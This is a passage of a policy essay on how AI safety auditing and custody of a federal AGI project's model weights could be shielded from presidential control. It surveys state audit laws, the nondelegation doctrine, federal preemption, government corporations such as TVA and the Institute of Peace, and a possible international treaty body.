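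Illinois has nevertheless chosen something close to Gujarat's old system. A law signed by Governor JB Pritzker on July 6, 2026 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor must have expertise in frontier AI safety and check whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own published safety framework. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted report and send it to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

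The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties are small for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the developer still picks its auditor. The Act already lets a state agency charge large developers a fee to cover its administrative costs. Illinois could follow the Gujarat trial by assigning the auditors itself and adding their pay to that fee.

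The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a voluntary pilot program that will run from July 2027 to June 2030 with at most five verification organizations. Each organization that applies proposes which risks it will check and what level of risk is acceptable. A developer that passes can use the result as evidence when someone sues it for injury or property damage, but not when the state brings an enforcement action. The state's consumer protection commissioner may revoke an organization's approval if keeping it would not be "in the public interest", which is vague enough that an organization could worry about losing approval for displeasing the governor.

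The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) only orders a study of whether to establish independent verification, although Freedman writes that Virginia has passed a bill establishing it.

A federal scheme would face the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional limit on giving government power to private parties. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers set wages and hours for the whole industry. In 1940, the Court upheld a revised law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change the proposals.

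The commission's review does not have to be strict. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund whose private administrator calculates figures that the FCC uses to set companies' contributions. The challengers complained that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the figures, but the Court said it was enough that the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

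Courts disagree about whether a private body may enforce rules. A 2020 law lets a private authority investigate and fine people in horse racing, under the FTC's oversight. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled in June that the enforcement provisions were unconstitutional, and that *Consumers' Research* did not change this. The authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue without the FTC's permission, and the court thought the FTC's review at the end came too late. The Sixth Circuit upheld the same law because the FTC can review penalties and could write rules to control investigations. As of early September, the Supreme Court had not said whether it would hear the cases.

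An AI auditor that only tested models and published the results would probably be safe under either ruling. But if a developer needed the auditor's certificate to release a model, a federal agency would have to be able to overrule the auditor. After *Slaughter*, the President can fire that agency's leaders, so he would control the people who make the final decision.

The president could also pressure the auditors directly. They might need security clearances for the most sensitive tests, and many would want federal contracts. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances and review contracts connected with several law firms whose clients or lawyers he disliked. Four firms sued and won in the district courts, but nine others made deals with him. A small testing company would have less money for a lawsuit than any of these firms.

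### State regulators

The President cannot fire the attorney general of Illinois, whom the state's voters elect. State officials exercise state power, so *Slaughter* does not apply to them. Unlike a private auditor, they can punish a company, and a state could in principle require developers to get a license. Illinois lawmakers estimate that their state, California and New York make up about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026). Avoiding all three would be expensive for a developer, and following the strictest rules everywhere is often simpler.

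States have almost no power over a federal AGI project. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Maryland could not require the driver of a federal mail truck to have a state license. Similarly, Illinois could hardly require the example board to get a license, and a state official could not stop the two remaining members from giving the weights to the armed forces.

States can regulate private AI developers only as long as Congress allows it. A valid federal statute preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law, but a President cannot repeal a state law by himself. So far the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely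 to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

In July the FTC proposed a policy statement saying that federal law overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The vote was two to none, since the commission had no Democrats left. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. An agency with delegated power can sometimes override state law through a binding regulation, but a policy statement is a much weaker basis for doing so.

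Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before a court decided the lawsuits that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had brought over it. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which is based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, because Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

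Minnesota has kept its ban on AI tools that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, despite a lawsuit from xAI. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the Justice Department had backed the company. A federal judge then refused to block the law and found "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The state's interest in protecting people from sexualized images is unusually easy to defend, so the ruling is only modest evidence of how a law on catastrophic risks would fare.

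Congress is the bigger threat to state regulation. A bipartisan House proposal in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The July text of the FRONTIER Act was narrower, but it would still have barred new state obligations on developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. Representative Trahan's November version would let states keep any rules that are more protective than the federal ones. If Congress let the Commerce Department decide which rules qualify, the President could influence the decision.

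Even if no statute preempted state AI laws, a President could use export controls or the Defense Production Act against a developer that had met every state's requirements. State regulators could make private AI safer, but they could not protect a developer from presidential action.

### A corporation chartered by Congress

Congress could also put the AGI project in a corporation with its own directors, staff and bank account, and declare in the charter that the corporation is not part of the government. Congress did this with Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, but the Supreme Court has twice refused to treat the declaration as decisive.

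In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued after Amtrak rejected his political billboard for Penn Station in New York. The Court ruled that the First Amendment binds Amtrak as it binds any federal agency. Congress had set up the railroad by statute to serve public goals, and the government had permanently kept the power to choose most of its directors.

The second case began when Congress let Amtrak help set performance standards that affected the freight railroads whose tracks it uses. The freight companies argued that Congress had given regulatory power to a private business. In 2015 the Supreme Court again treated Amtrak as governmental, because the political branches control its board, define its mission and supervise its budget. But in 2016 the D.C. Circuit ruled against Amtrak, holding that a company with its own commercial interests may not regulate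 its competitors, even if it belongs to the government. An AGI corporation that sold access to its models could face the same problem if it also licensed private developers.

A corporation that only trained models and held the weights would avoid that objection, but the president could probably still dismiss its directors. The closest existing example is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to build dams and supply electricity. It now also runs nuclear plants and funds itself from electricity sales. President Roosevelt fired its chairman in 1938, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal even though *Humphrey's Executor* was only a few years old.

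In August 2020 Trump fired two TVA directors, including the chairman, because he objected to a plan to outsource technology jobs. The TVA dropped the plan within days. In spring 2025 he fired two more directors, which left the board without a quorum for months. The TVA's income gives it some freedom from the annual budget, but it did not protect the directors from removal.

The US Institute of Peace had stronger protection on paper. Congress set it up in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation to study and help resolve foreign conflicts, and its statute limits the President's grounds for removing directors. In March 2025 Trump fired most of the board anyway. The three remaining members, the Secretaries of State and Defense and the head of a military university, replaced the institute's president. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency entered the building with police help.

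Within weeks, the new leaders dismissed nearly all the staff and transferred the building to another federal agency. In May a district judge ruled the takeover unlawful, partly because she thought the institute did not exercise executive power. In June the D.C. Circuit suspended her ruling because it thought promoting peace abroad was probably an executive function, even though the institute regulated nobody. An AGI corporation would find it harder to win such a case, since its work would matter far more to the armed forces. New leaders could also transfer its model weights more easily than a building.

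The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to local radio and television stations, resisted for longer. Under its charter, it is not a federal agency, and another provision bars federal officials from controlling it. In April 2025 Trump fired three of its five directors by email. A judge refused to block the firings, but the three kept working, and in July the Justice Department sued to remove them. That month Congress canceled about $1.1 billion of the corporation's funding at Trump's request. The corporation's board voted to dissolve it in January 2026.

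Congress could try to make an AGI corporation private by letting the government choose only a minority of its directors. It did this in 1962 with Comsat, a company that developed commercial satellite communications. The President appointed three of Comsat's 15 directors and private shareholders elected the rest, so he could not have taken over the board by dismissing his appointees. But a private AGI corporation would be subject to the limits on delegating power to private parties, so it could regulate other developers only under the supervision of a federal agency.

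Like any company, a private AGI corporation could refuse to give its model weights to the armed forces but would still be exposed to the President's other powers. It would not answer to the public as a government board does, because most of its directors would answer to shareholders.

### An international body

One ambitious precedent for taking a dangerous technology out of national control is an American plan from 1946. In March, a group that included David Lilienthal, soon to lead the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and the plants capable of making bomb material. Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working.

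A similar authority for AI could train the models, hold the weights and decide who could use them. A council of member governments would appoint its director. The director and engineers would carry out a treaty for all the members, so they would not be exercising the President's executive power and he could not fire them. Nobody has tested this in court, but it follows from how international organizations already work.

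The American representative on the council would have no such independence. The President would choose them, tell them how to vote and replace them at will, as he does with the US ambassador to the United Nations. If decisions required every member's agreement, he could block any use of the models but could not order one that the other governments opposed.

A president might still be able to force out the head of an international oversight body. In 2002 the United States campaigned against José Bustani, the head of the organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Its members voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstaining, to dismiss him in the middle of his term. An international tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get the job back. Removing him was much harder than firing an official by letter, because the United States first had to persuade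 dozens of governments.

A treaty body would have little coercive power over companies in the United States. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit held that later decisions by countries in the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, were not binding law in American courts. It reasoned that treating them as binding would raise serious constitutional questions about giving lawmaking power to an international body. If a treaty body refused to license a developer in California, a federal agency would have to enforce the refusal, and the President controls those agencies. Inspections would also depend on the President. The American law that carries out the chemical weapons treaty lets him refuse an inspection that he thinks would threaten national security.

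The President may also be able to withdraw from an AI treaty on his own. President Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan without the Senate's approval, and the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress in 1979. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organizations. Congress passed a law in 2023 that bars a President from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and it could apply the same rule to an AI treaty. No court has decided whether such a rule is valid.

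If the authority's computers were in Texas, the United States might not even need to leave the treaty to seize them. The treaty could bar American officials from the site, but the authority would have no army to keep them out. To address this problem, the planners of 1946 proposed spreading atomic plants across several countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its own territory would alert the others without gaining a decisive advantage. Spreading out sites works less well for AI, because one complete copy of the weights is as useful as several.

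The treaty body could keep every complete copy of the weights outside the United States, or encrypt them and divide the key among several countries, so that no government could use them alone. A President who wanted the model for a reckless operation could then not obtain it by firing officials or withdrawing from the treaty. The treaty body could avoid the trade-off in training models, holding the weights and controlling their use, because its power would come from possessing the weights rather than from authority over Americans.

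That protection would have serious drawbacks. Congress and American judges would lose control of the weights along with the President, and American voters would have even less say. The host country could seize the weights, as the United States could have in Texas. A President would also have to sign the treaty, and the Senate or Congress would have to approve it. A later President who regretted the agreement could withhold American money and chips from the authority and ask a private developer at home for a comparable model.
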